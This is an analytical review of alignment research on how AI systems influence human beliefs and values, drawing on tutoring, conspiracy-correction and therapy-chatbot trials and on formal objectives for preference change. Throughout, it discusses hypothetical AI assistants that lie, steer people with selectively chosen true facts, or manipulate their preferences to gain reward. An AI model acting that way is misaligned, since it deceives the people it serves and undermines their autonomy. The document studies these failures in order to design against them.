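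In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 165 British pupils got either written hints or one-to-one tutoring when they made a mistake. Each tutoring session was randomly assigned to a human or an AI, and human tutors checked every message the AI drafted. Pupils who had worked with the AI got the first question on the next topic right 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils with a human tutor alone and 56.2 per cent for those who got written hints. The difference between AI and human tutors could be due to chance. A tutor that holds back the answer can irritate pupils, and the human tutors most often changed the AI's messages to adjust the pace before a pupil became exasperated. One tutor described pupils who had found the answer and wanted to leave while the AI was still asking them to explain it.

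So a learner's reaction at the time is a poor measure of teaching. Li and colleagues found higher exam results but no improvement in course evaluations, so a system rewarded through the ordinary evaluations would have received no reward for the extra learning. In a survey specifically about the AI, students who thought it had improved the course outnumbered those who thought it had made it worse by 16 to 1, but only about 41 per cent of students responded.

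### Correcting false beliefs

Correcting a false belief can also change a person's other beliefs and intentions. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to them. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief fell even among people whose beliefs were deeply entrenched. The conversations also weakened belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed and changed participants' stated intentions.

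The 20 per cent figure is provisional. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that *Science* has published a formal notice about the paper. The researchers had learned of inconsistencies in their reporting and problems in the public dataset that made some values hard to reproduce. They investigated and found that the manuscript and the published analysis used different rules for screening participants. Costello and colleagues have since deposited a correction archive. Its description still gives a reduction of about 20 per cent, but it repeats the wording of the original abstract, so it doesn't show whether the figure holds after correction.

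Later experiments make it less likely that the whole effect was a mistake. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to find out what made it work, and belief fell in most of them. Its explanation is that the evidence persuades people. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the method worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human. This is evidence against the idea that people change their minds only because they regard a machine as neutral. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the approach to beliefs with a long history of causing harm. Several of these researchers also worked on the original study, so the results are not fully independent.

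A 20 per cent fall is a modest change for any one person. Someone who put their confidence at 80 out of 100 would drop to 64 and would still believe the theory. *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, in Science News, reports that most participants still believed afterwards. It also quotes Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, who thinks the needs that draw people to such theories remain. He compares the theories to junk food that leaves people hungry. If he is right, a person may need more than facts, and an AI that tried to meet those needs would be changing much more than a belief.

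This would still benefit someone like Bob after his conversion. He might not welcome it beforehand, so a system guided only by his present preferences might never begin the conversation. The same persuasive skill could also promote a false claim.

### Depression and addiction

Therapy tries to change moods and habits of thought and, in addiction, to weaken cravings. Most of the chatbot trials concern depression and use cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and routines that keep them unwell. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten studies with 1,301 participants and finds that chatbot users were about 0.4 SD less depressed than the control groups afterwards, though results varied a lot between studies. Eight studies with 1,161 participants showed practically no effect on anxiety.

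Much of this evidence covers only a few weeks. One of the earliest trials, summarised in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, gave college students a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks. Their depression fell by about 0.44 SD relative to students who only received information. A later trial with 160 participants, reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, compared Woebot's rule-based version with one that used generative AI. It also lasted two weeks and had no follow-up. Depression often returns, so a short trial can easily overstate what a person gains.

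Therabot, a newer chatbot, uses generative AI to conduct the therapy. Heinz and colleagues tested a month of treatment with it in a randomised trial of 210 patients, published in 2025. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health, singles out the trial as especially relevant. The patients had depression, anxiety and other conditions, so the trial is a better guide to clinical use than studies of students who feel low, though a month is still a short time.

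None of this measures what happens to someone like Sam. *Artificial intelligence as a predictive tool for mental health status* lists substance use among the problems that chatbot therapy has reduced, but the trial it describes, with 83 university students, measured depression and anxiety. It would be rash to apply the depression figure to smoking or drinking, because few depressed people want to stay depressed, whereas a smoker can want both to quit and to have a cigarette, and the wish for a cigarette may be the one an AI encounters in conversation. The chatbot that Carroll trained on thumbs-up ratings shows how badly such conversations can go.

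### Arguments and personal growth

A good argument can change a person's judgement without adding any new facts. It might convince someone that they owe more to their elderly parents than they had assumed. The evidence that AI helps people with this kind of thinking is thin. Sutton told Science News that a growing body of work suggests talking to chatbots can improve moral reasoning, but that is a general remark about the field, with no estimate of the effect's size.

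Part of the difficulty is measuring whether a change is an improvement. Researchers can do this for maths scores and belief in conspiracy theories, because maths questions have right answers and most conspiracy theories are false. If a conversation leads someone to give up meat, researchers can record that they changed their mind and check whether they are still vegetarian a year later, but can't establish that the new view is better without taking a side in the argument about eating meat.

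Personal growth is even harder to measure, because it may take years. The tutoring trials contain a few hints. In the British study, three of the five supervisors the LearnLM Team interviewed said the AI had improved their own teaching. One had thought it was her job to identify a pupil's misunderstanding herself, but now asked the pupil to explain their thinking. She was glad that her idea of good tutoring had changed. However, there were few interviews and no comparison group. In the study by Li and colleagues, six classes used AI to get students to reflect on what the course meant to them personally, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of that exercise from everything else the tools did.

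The benefits could be large despite the lack of evidence, because what a person comes to care about affects the rest of their life in a way that two extra correct answers on a test do not. Without that evidence, anyone who wants to permit this kind of influence for its benefits is relying mostly on what human teachers, friends and books have done for people.

### Is withholding help a harm?

If an AI could help someone change but its objective prevents it from doing so, the person may have been wronged, or may only have missed out on something good. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that it can be a wrong, and that designers must avoid two failures: AI that changes people's values illegitimately, and AI that prevents legitimate changes. Roughly, she considers a change legitimate when the person directs it themselves. Objectives that block influence address the first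 failure but may make the second more likely.

Ammann accepts that preventing a change isn't necessarily wrong just because the change would have been acceptable. To argue that it can be wrong, she imagines a society that systematically or arbitrarily keeps people from pursuits that might change what they value. Suppose it barred adults from taking up music or from studying a religion they weren't born into. Most people would call that authoritarian, even if everyone kept the values they already had and was content with them.

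Ammann gives two reasons for this reaction, each based on a different idea of freedom. One is freedom from arbitrary power, an idea she takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. The other is self-determination, which Charles Taylor describes as the extent to which people have shaped their own lives. She adds that people would want this freedom protected for everyone if they had to choose rules without knowing their own place in society, as in John Rawls's thought experiment. She also argues, drawing on John Stuart Mill, that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

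An AI can have such an effect without forbidding anything. Ammann borrows the idea of value collapse from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people express a value as a number, such as a grade average or a daily step count, they begin to overlook what it doesn't measure, and after a while they may no longer notice that anything is missing. AI can strengthen this effect by pursuing the stated value more effectively and in more areas of life. Her example is George, who asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it suggests only hobbies that fit his existing values, he is less likely to find one he would have learned to love.

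An obvious objection is that failing to help people isn't the same as obstructing them. The imagined society bars people from the music school, while an AI that declines to teach music doesn't stop anyone from learning it elsewhere. Sam can still see his doctor, and George can ask a friend. On this view, an influence-blocking objective deprives people of a benefit, perhaps a large one, but doesn't restrict their freedom. Most of us go without help from strangers every day, and those strangers don't wrong us by not helping.

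Ammann's objection is stronger against some objectives than others. Under initial reward, the Overcooked robot obstructs its human partner by keeping them away from the onions. Constrained real-time reward forbids this, because preventing a change that would have happened without the AI also violates the constraint. It is therefore among the objectives least open to the objection, even though it forbids the most help.

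A lot depends on whether "without the AI" means that nobody built the system or that people have it but it does nothing. The two differ once people rely on the system. About a quarter of the instructors in the trial by Li and colleagues noticed changes in how students used human help, and one reported fewer visits to office hours. If a college cut its teaching staff because it had an AI tutor, and the tutor's objective then stopped it from changing what students know, those students would be worse off than if the tutor had never existed, so it seems wrong to call their loss a missed benefit. The same goes for a therapy chatbot that invites people to seek help but is not allowed to give it, because someone who relied on the invitation may have stopped looking elsewhere.

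The objectives block beneficial influence even if there is less value change to protect than Ammann supposes. Perhaps people's deepest values are, by definition, ones they would never want to lose, and what looks like a new value is only a better understanding of how to serve an old one. George, for example, may always have valued beauty and now found it in pottery. An objective that protects the cognitive state θ still blocks that discovery, because θ includes beliefs as well as values.

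For a recommender or a general assistant that people can easily ignore, the objection seems largely correct, and withheld help is a missed benefit. It becomes a harm when the system has displaced other help or keeps people from changing. A designer choosing between objectives still has to count missed benefits, because a student who could have learned more loses the same amount whether we call the loss a harm or a missed benefit. Ammann thinks technology might help people develop their values, but she doesn't conclude from her argument that AI should try to improve them. For now, she considers the exploitation of their malleability the more imminent threat.

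## Could an AI be free to correct beliefs but not to change preferences?

Teaching and correcting false beliefs have the best evidence behind them of all the kinds of help that influence-blocking objectives put at risk, and both work mainly by changing what people think is true. This suggests a simple exception in which the designer divides the cognitive state θ into beliefs b and values v, protects v, and leaves b open to influence. An assistant could then tell Sam what smoking does to his lungs but couldn't try to change how he feels about cigarettes.

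Carroll and colleagues don't separate beliefs from preferences in their model, so a rule against changing θ forbids chemistry lessons as well as propaganda. Farquhar and colleagues let the designer choose what to protect, but their own example, a person's political beliefs, includes both factual beliefs, such as how high unemployment is, and views about what the government should do. The system gets no credit for the effects of correcting the unemployment figure if the designer protects all of these beliefs, but it can if the designer protects only the views. The choice of variable therefore partly determines whether an objective allows for teaching. Farquhar and colleagues call this choice "a complicated ethical decision" and admit that it's often unclear where to draw the boundaries.

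### A patient who misjudges a risk

Suppose a patient can have a treatment that is certain to prevent a disease but sometimes causes a serious side effect. She values avoiding the disease at +2 and the side effect at −100, and refusing treatment scores 0. She believes that the risk of the side effect is 5 per cent, so the treatment is worth

2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3

to her, and she refuses. Her assistant knows from good trials that the risk is only 0.01 per cent. If it tells her and she believes it, the treatment is worth

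2 − 0.0001 × 100 = 1.99

and she accepts. (She would accept at any risk below 2 per cent.) Her values haven't changed, and she dreads the side effect exactly as much as before.

Objectives that don't separate the beliefs in θ from the preferences get this case wrong. Initial reward evaluates every outcome from the standpoint of the patient who believes the risk is 5 per cent. She scores the treatment at −3, so the assistant says nothing. Her veto has the same effect under ParetoUD, and constrained real-time reward forbids the assistant from correcting her belief.

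Opening b to influence isn't enough to solve the problem, because the assistant could also lie. If the objective fixes her values but uses whatever beliefs she holds at the time, the assistant scores 1.99 whenever she believes the risk is 0.01 per cent, whether or not it is. Carroll and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to score everything as the person would score it if their beliefs were correct. Combined with her starting values, this gives

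U = Σ R_{(b*, v₀)}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where b* stands for correct beliefs and v₀ for the values she started with. The table compares the three ways of scoring. In both columns, she starts out believing that the risk is 5 per cent, the assistant tells her it is 0.01 per cent, and she accepts the treatment.

| How the objective scores the treatment | True risk 0.01%: the assistant is honest | True risk 5%: the assistant lies |
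|---|---|---|
| Her starting beliefs and starting values | −3 | −3 |
| Her current beliefs and starting values | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Correct beliefs and her starting values | 1.99 | −3 |

Only the objective in the last row rewards the honest assistant and not the liar, but it doesn't rule out every lie. If the true risk is 1 per cent, the treatment is worth +1 to her, and the assistant could persuade her by saying either "1 per cent" or "0.01 per cent". Both answers score +1, so the objective gives the assistant no reason to prefer the truth.

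### A rule against making beliefs worse

Kanwal and Tran propose a rule about the beliefs themselves. They model beliefs and preferences as separate states, and their influence budget limits only changes in preferences. (They write θ for preferences alone, so their θ corresponds to v.) For beliefs, they propose a constraint that they call epistemic integrity:

E[err(bⱼ,ₜ₊₁)] ≤ err(bⱼ,ₜ) for every belief j that helps to form a preference

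Here err measures how far a belief is from what the evidence supports. The expected error in each of these beliefs must not rise from one step to the next. Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint only to factual error, not to moral disagreement. They support it with their earlier research on students, in which they found that inaccurate folk theories can shape educational preferences and that correcting the theories changes the preferences.

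The patient's assistant satisfies this constraint whether it tells her the true figure or says nothing, because silence leaves her error unchanged. The reason to teach her therefore has to come from the rest of the objective, which for Kanwal and Tran is an estimate of the person's well-being.

How much the constraint protects the patient depends on how the designer measures error. Suppose she believes her risk is 5 per cent, the true risk is 1 per cent, and the assistant tells her it is 0.01 per cent. If she believes this lie, her estimate moves closer to the truth. Her squared error falls from 0.0016 to about 0.0001, so the constraint allows the lie. Another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the believed risk from the true one, heavily penalises treating a real danger as almost impossible. By that measure her error rises from about 0.025 to 0.036, so the constraint forbids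 the lie. Kanwal and Tran suggest measures of both kinds but do not choose between them.

The formula also compares a person's error with what it was a moment ago, not with what it would have been without the AI. If a friend keeps passing on rumours about the treatment, the patient's error may rise whatever the assistant does, even if it says nothing. No policy then satisfies the constraint. Comparing with inaction would fix this. A teacher would also want the constraint to apply to a whole course instead of each step, because a pupil who is first taught to picture an atom as a tiny solar system has a definite false belief until a later lesson corrects it.

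### Two explanations for the same choice

A system that may correct beliefs but not change values has to know which of them it is changing. Kanwal and Tran accept that both are hidden and that the system must infer them from behaviour, feedback and language. The patient's refusal doesn't reveal which combination of belief and value she holds. She might believe the risk is 5 per cent and score the side effect at −100, or believe the risk is 0.01 per cent and score the side effect at −50,000. She would refuse in both cases, because the treatment is worth −3 to her either way.

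Her later acceptance is just as ambiguous. She may have learned that the risk is 0.01 per cent, or she may still believe it is 5 per cent, but the assistant has soothed her until she scores the side effect at only −0.2. The treatment is worth 1.99 in both cases, but in the second the assistant has changed her values, which the split was supposed to prevent.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes, including any false beliefs. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward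 function into that policy. To prove this, it is enough to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

Watching the patient for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows her policy perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation may not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. These include that she wants nothing, that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and that she always does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that any sensible account of a real person is more complicated than these.

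The best reply is that people make this distinction every day. A doctor whose patient refuses treatment can usually tell a misunderstanding from a considered choice, and other doctors would often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they don't get from observation alone. Designers could build such assumptions into an assistant. If it assumes that the patient is honest, for example, it can ask her what she thinks the risk is. If it assumes that she is roughly rational, it can ask how she would bet on whether a stranger will suffer the side effect, since her answer depends on how likely she thinks the side effect is, not on how much she fears it for herself.

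This works well enough for a conversation in a clinic, but it is much less help to a recommender that sees only clicks. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard methods for learning preferences can mistake a weak chess player for someone who is trying to lose. Even good assumptions can be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, and that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

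### Steering people with true facts

An assistant that never says anything false can still choose which truths to mention. Suppose a man with back pain is considering an operation. He is 70 per cent confident that it would relieve the pain, and in fact it would. He values relief at +10 and the short recovery he expects at −8. The operation's expected value to him is 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1, so he declines.

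The assistant then shows him a true and relevant study, which raises his confidence to 90 per cent and reduces his squared error from 0.09 to 0.01. The operation is now worth +1 to him, so he agrees to it. But the assistant hasn't told him that recovery takes months, which he would score at −15. With correct beliefs, he would value the operation at 10 − 15 = −5.

Epistemic integrity allows all of this, since one belief improved and the other stayed as it was. The man's two mistakes had cancelled each other out, so when the assistant corrected only one, it led him from the right decision to the wrong one. Checking the accuracy of each statement, as experiments on persuasive AI can do, wouldn't catch the problem either.

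Selecting facts can't be wrong in itself, because nobody can mention everything. A good teacher leaves out most of what they know, and the chatbot in the conspiracy-belief trials picked its evidence to suit each person. Whether selection is acceptable seems to depend on whether the speaker picks a fact because it matters to the listener's decision or because it will move the listener in a particular direction. Scoring by correct beliefs partly captures this distinction. It values the operation at −5, so an assistant with that objective has no reason to steer the man towards it. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly define manipulation as pushing people into situations where they choose very badly by their own reward function.

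This reply has two limits. First, when several options are about equally good by a person's own values, scoring the assistant by whether the person's beliefs are correct gives it no reason to avoid steering them toward one. If two degree courses would suit a student equally well, the assistant could decide which one she takes by choosing what to tell her first. Second, the way the assistant presents information can influence a person without changing any of their beliefs. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. Neither description contains an error, so a rule about error gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Kanwal and Tran treat the way an AI presents information as a separate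 part of their model that designers can set and adjust.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

The patient example assumes that the assistant knows the true risk. In practice, it has only an estimate, and if the estimate is wrong, the assistant may replace a true belief with a false one. An estimate that is right for people in general may also be wrong for her. The risk could be 0.01 per cent for the average patient but 5 per cent for someone with her medical history, which she may know better than the assistant does.

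The same worry arises in politics, where people who wouldn't trust designers to rank political beliefs may not trust them to list factual errors either. Whether a minimum wage reduces employment is a factual question, but a company that programmed its assistant to correct users who gave one of the answers would be taking part in politics.

The obvious defence is that most corrections, such as fixing a sum or the date of an appointment, don't require a theory of knowledge. Kanwal and Tran advise using their constraint cautiously where evidence is limited. For forecasts they suggest the Brier score, which compares stated probabilities with what actually happens, so that events rather than the designer determine how accurate a forecast was. They also distinguish ignorance that evidence could reduce from chance. If the patient is the one person in 10,000 who suffers the side effect, that doesn't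 show that the assistant misinformed her.

An assistant can also give its evidence and say how sure it is, so that the patient has a chance to mention her medical history. This seems the right approach for most contested questions, but a more cautious system will do less to correct false beliefs on divisive subjects, and some of those beliefs do serious harm.

### Values that rest on beliefs

The patient's score of −100 for the side effect may depend on a belief as well as a value. Suppose the side effect is a tremor, she plays the violin for a living, and she thinks the tremor would be permanent. If the assistant tells her that it lasts a month, her score might change to −10. A designer who defined v as her score for the side effect has forbidden the assistant to tell her this. If the designer had listed "permanent tremor" and "month-long tremor" as separate outcomes, her score for each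 would have stayed the same and only her beliefs would have changed.

Carroll and colleagues refer to Franz Dietrich and Christian List's distinction between derived and fundamental preferences. The patient's wish to refuse treatment is derived, because it depends on what she believes the treatment would do. Her wish to go on playing the violin is more fundamental. The best way to preserve the separation between correcting beliefs and changing preferences is to protect only fundamental preferences and allow correction of everything derived from them.

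That works for the patient, who could probably explain what she is afraid of, but less well for someone who dislikes the newcomers in his town and says it's because they commit most of the burglaries. Learning the true figures might end his dislike, or it might reveal that the burglaries were only an excuse. He may not know which himself. Kanwal and Tran also review research suggesting that people often construct their preferences on the spot, influenced by the wording and the alternatives offered. In those cases there may be no deeper value for the designer to protect.

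If a correction does change the man's attitude, a path-specific objective that protects v would still reward the assistant for direct benefits, such as saving him the cost of a burglar alarm he doesn't need, and wouldn't stop his attitude from changing. Under Kanwal and Tran's influence budget, the change in attitude uses up part of the allowance, so the assistant might have to stop correcting him to stay within it. A ban on any change in v would prevent the assistant from starting. The split between beliefs and preferences therefore fits much better with an objective that leaves value change unrewarded than with one that limits or forbids it.

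### When the facts aren't the problem

Some people need more than correct beliefs. Sam may know exactly how dangerous smoking is and crave cigarettes anyway. The assistant could still correct some mistakes that keep him smoking, such as the belief he might have that three failed attempts prove he can never quit. But addiction treatment also aims to weaken the craving, and if the craving belongs to v, the split either forbids the assistant from weakening it or doesn't reward it for doing so.

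A designer could answer that a craving isn't really a value. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having several layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values. If v included only the deeper layers, the assistant could change Sam's cravings while leaving his commitments alone. This is probably the best way to extend the split to addiction. However, it depends on how a real person's preferences are divided into layers, which Kanwal and Tran don't specify. It also assumes that Sam's wish to quit is deeper than his wish to smoke. That may be true of Sam, but a designer can't assume it about everyone who enjoys something unhealthy.

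Moral argument is harder to classify as changing either beliefs or preferences. Someone who gives up meat after a conversation may have become convinced that animal suffering matters more than she had thought. Some philosophers hold that moral views can be true or false much as factual ones can, and on that view she has corrected a belief. But if designers adopted it, the assistant could treat any moral view it disagreed with as an error, and users' values would have little protection. Kanwal and Tran avoid this by not allowing the assistant to correct moral views, so it could tell her everything about how farms treat animals but couldn't argue that she ought to care. Someone who defends separating beliefs from preferences can accept this limit, since it would still allow most teaching and factual correction. They can then argue that moral persuasion needs a separate rule.

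## Could an AI be allowed to make changes the person would endorse?

An assistant that may correct facts but not change values can do little about Sam's craving, and it can't teach anyone to enjoy opera. An endorsement test would allow both kinds of help, because it lets an AI change what someone wants if that person approves of the change, or would approve under conditions the designer specifies. Choosing whose approval counts is difficult because the person before the change and the person after it may disagree. Designers could also use what a better-informed version of the person would want, or the person's views on how their preferences should be allowed to change.

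### Approval in advance

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who hates his addiction. The man wants the drug and also wants to stay off it. He wants to act on the desire to stay off it, and this is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about his own desires. Course notes at Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that such a man can meaningfully call what moves him to take the drug "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with a wanton, who has conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on.

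If approval in advance is enough, an AI may weaken the unwilling addict's craving. It may not weaken the wanton's, since he has no view on the matter, or that of a willing addict who is content as he is. The designer doesn't have to decide that cravings matter less than other desires, because the unwilling addict has already ranked his own. The test could also separate Bob from Diana, whose cases have the same numbers. Tired Diana may wish she felt like exercising, whereas Bob presumably has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. (If Diana just wants an evening on the couch, the trainer should leave her alone.)

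A person can even approve in advance of influence that they will object to when it happens. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Sam could similarly ask in the morning to be coached during his evening craving, knowing that the coaching will annoy him by then.

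A second-order desire can be harmful, though. Someone with anorexia may want to stop feeling hungry, and an AI that helped her do so would make her illness worse, even though she approved of the change. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman and other critics of Frankfurt have asked why desires about desires should have special authority when upbringing or pressure can produce them too.

Approval in advance also works badly for growth that the person can't yet appreciate. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Agnes Callard discusses people who set out to appreciate something, such as classical music, before they can fully grasp its value. They know their appreciation is incomplete and want to improve it, and Callard calls their reasons proleptic. She argues that learning to value something new can't be analysed as satisfying values the person already has. If she is right, an AI that infers what someone would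 approve of from her present desires will undervalue this kind of growth. For example, a woman who finds opera boring might buy a ticket because she suspects she is missing something. Her enjoyment scores count against opera, so the AI would do better to ask her what she is trying to do.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, accepts that the phenomenon is real but finds her theory "more baffling than enlightening". The reviewer complains that the learners she describes respect their pursuits intellectually without wanting to engage in them. Real music students probably enjoy some of what they hear from the start, which would give an AI more evidence to work with than Callard's account suggests. But neither view helps much with someone like George, who would love pottery but can't approve of that change in advance because he has never thought about it.

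Some changes are hard to judge in advance, even after careful thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that a transformative experience teaches people what it is like, which they couldn't have known without having it, and may also change their core preferences or goals. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, only teaches people what it is like. Becoming a vampire would also change their core preferences or goals. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines Dracula inviting someone to become a vampire. That person already knows as much about vampires as any human can, but still doesn't know what being one is like. Recommendations from happy vampires aren't much help, because those vampires judge the life by tastes they acquired by becoming vampires.

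In her book on the subject, Paul suggests choosing instead by whether you want to discover what the new life and preferences would be like. An AI could ask people that, and many could answer honestly. Few of the changes an AI is likely to make are as drastic as becoming a vampire, and some are easy to reverse, since someone can try opera for a month and then stop.

Callard thinks that even large changes are usually gradual. As Thomason explains in a review of *Aspiration*, people who become parents imagine parenthood, try to learn about it and spend time with children, and the moment of decision is only one part of a longer process. This suggests that an AI should ask for approval in stages, so that each decision draws on some experience of the change. The weakness is that each approval after the first comes from someone who has already changed a little. Bob might refuse an offer to make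 him a conspiracy theorist but accept one slightly odd video after another until he had become one.

### Bob is glad it happened

People know more about a change after they have been through it, so a designer could go by their later judgement instead. Carroll and colleagues mention a proposal of this kind for nudges, which are small changes in how an institution presents a choice to steer people. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. This standard would allow the opera lessons if the woman came to love opera. It would also allow a tutor to irritate pupils who are later glad they learned, but it would stop an assistant from pushing Derek to become a poet if he would hate that career.

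Kanwal and Tran turn the idea into a constraint called reflective endorsement. They write τ for everything that happens during the interaction and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end. The constraint is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is, looking back, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designer will tolerate. D is high when the person, judging by their final preferences, would rather that some readily available alternative had happened.

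Kanwal and Tran leave the exact measure open. A simple choice is the gap between the best available score and the actual one, with the final self judging both. Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy videos for ten steps. The converted Bob scores each step at +100, for a total of 1,000, which is the highest available, so D is zero. If the system does nothing for ten steps, D is also zero, because natural Bob scores each step at 10 and would have hated the videos. The constraint therefore allows the system either to convert Bob completely or to leave him alone.

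The objective does forbid converting Bob late. If the system does nothing for nine steps and shows a conspiracy video at the tenth, Bob ends up converted and scores the whole interaction at −800, because he wishes the system had converted him sooner. He would have scored ten videos at 1,000, so D is 1,800. Similarly, suppose Sam finds coaching a nuisance and the assistant coaches him only at the last step. Once he has quit, he scores the interaction at 5 when 25 was available. He regrets not quitting earlier, and the measure counts that regret against the help he did get.

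A designer could fix this by comparing what actually happens only with what would happen without help. Sam's late coaching then passes by 5 to 0. But Bob's late conversion also passes, because the converted Bob scores ten steps of inaction at −1,000, which is worse than the −800 he gives to what actually happens.

The result also depends on when the interaction ends. Sam may be miserable a week after his last cigarette and grateful a year later, while a new smoker may be happy for decades before he falls ill. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraint depends on the chosen end point, and suggest that a designer could instead require endorsement over a period of time or give less weight to regret in the distant future.

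Reflective endorsement, the person's later approval, is only one of five proposed limits on how the system may change someone, and the others could stop Bob's conversion. Epistemic integrity would forbid it if the theories were false, and bounded influence would count it against the influence budget. Inner coherence restricts conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, but it may not protect Bob, since a thorough conversion could leave all the layers in agreement. The last limit, empowerment under uncertainty, requires the system to keep a person's future options open when it isn't sure what they want.

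These limits provide most of the protection in Bob's case, but they protect him less if the influence involves no false beliefs. Suppose the system gives Bob a passion for online poker while telling him the odds accurately. He is glad of it afterwards and his beliefs are correct, so the influence budget and the requirement to keep his options open provide most of the protection. However, the budget restricts a new passion for poker just as much as a new passion for opera.

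Carroll and colleagues describe a stricter test by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, which requires people to agree both before and after a nudge that it is beneficial. He objects that later approval is misleading if the nudge manipulated the person into giving it. Unambiguous desirability generalises this test to a series of actions by an AI. Pettigrew's test protects Bob, who objects at the start, but it again rules out growth that people can't appreciate in advance.

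### A better-informed self

According to informed-desire theories, what is good for someone is what they would want if they had all the relevant information and thought about it clearly. Carroll and colleagues trace versions of this idea to the philosophers Roderick Firth and Richard Brandt, whose ideal observers are calm and impartial as well as fully informed. Carroll and colleagues find a similar idea in Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

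An AI could use such a self to judge everything. Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward:

U = Σ R_{θ*}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where θ* is the cognitive state that the designer considers authoritative. This gives attractive answers in the easy cases. An informed Bob knows that the conspiracy theories are false, so he rejects the videos. An informed Sam knows both what cigarettes are doing to him and what life is like without them, so he probably approves of the coaching. The patient who overestimated the risk of a side effect would accept her treatment.

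To work out what the patient would want, the AI has to imagine changing only one of her beliefs. Predicting what someone would want if they knew everything is much harder. A person with a vivid understanding of all the music ever written might have no interest in a beginner's opera course, but that doesn't show that a beginner would be wrong to take it. The philosopher Peter Railton proposes asking what the informed self would want the ordinary self to want. That seems right, but there may be no single informed self to ask. David Sobel has argued that nobody could hold first-hand knowledge of every possible life at once, because some ways of living depend on not having experienced the others. A lifelong believer and someone who has never believed each know something that the other can't fully know. The order in which a person learned about the possible lives might also affect which one they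 preferred.

We also can't check a prediction about what Sam would endorse if he were fully informed. If the assistant predicts that he will be glad to have quit, his doctor can ask him in a year. But Sam will never be fully informed, and Firth thought an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. In practice, the AI substitutes its own estimate for the person's judgement, and can then dismiss any protest by assuming the person would agree if they knew more. This is a serious weakness in a rule meant to protect people from manipulation.

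Even a correct description of the ideal self, θ*, could lead to bad results. Carroll and colleagues point out that maximising reward for θ* may still move the actual person away from θ*, just as maximising initial reward can turn Derek into a poet who hates poetry.

It is safer to let the informed self reject changes but not authorise them. Carroll and colleagues note that a designer using unambiguous desirability could also require agreement from a self the person could never actually become. An informed self could then veto the curious non-smoker's free cigarettes, for example, but each added veto also makes inaction more likely.

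### How the change came about

None of these tests takes much account of how the AI brings about a change. John Christman, a philosopher of autonomy, proposed in 1991 that whether a desire is someone's own depends on its history. Roughly, it is theirs only if they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Christman adds that their reflection must be reasonably rational and free from influences that interfere with it.

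Ammann's account of legitimate value change also concerns the process. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it dull but suspects there is something worthwhile in it, so he listens attentively for weeks and goes to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make members love the music. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system shows them video after video about its joys, and a few weeks later they are obsessed.

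All three end up loving jazz, so any difference in legitimacy must come from how their values changed. For Ammann, it depends on how far the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. By that standard, Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't. Finley's falls in between because the recommender didn't coerce them, but it took most of the initiative and may have encouraged compulsive watching. Cases like Finley's could become more common if, as *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues, AI is increasingly able to affect how people's values change.

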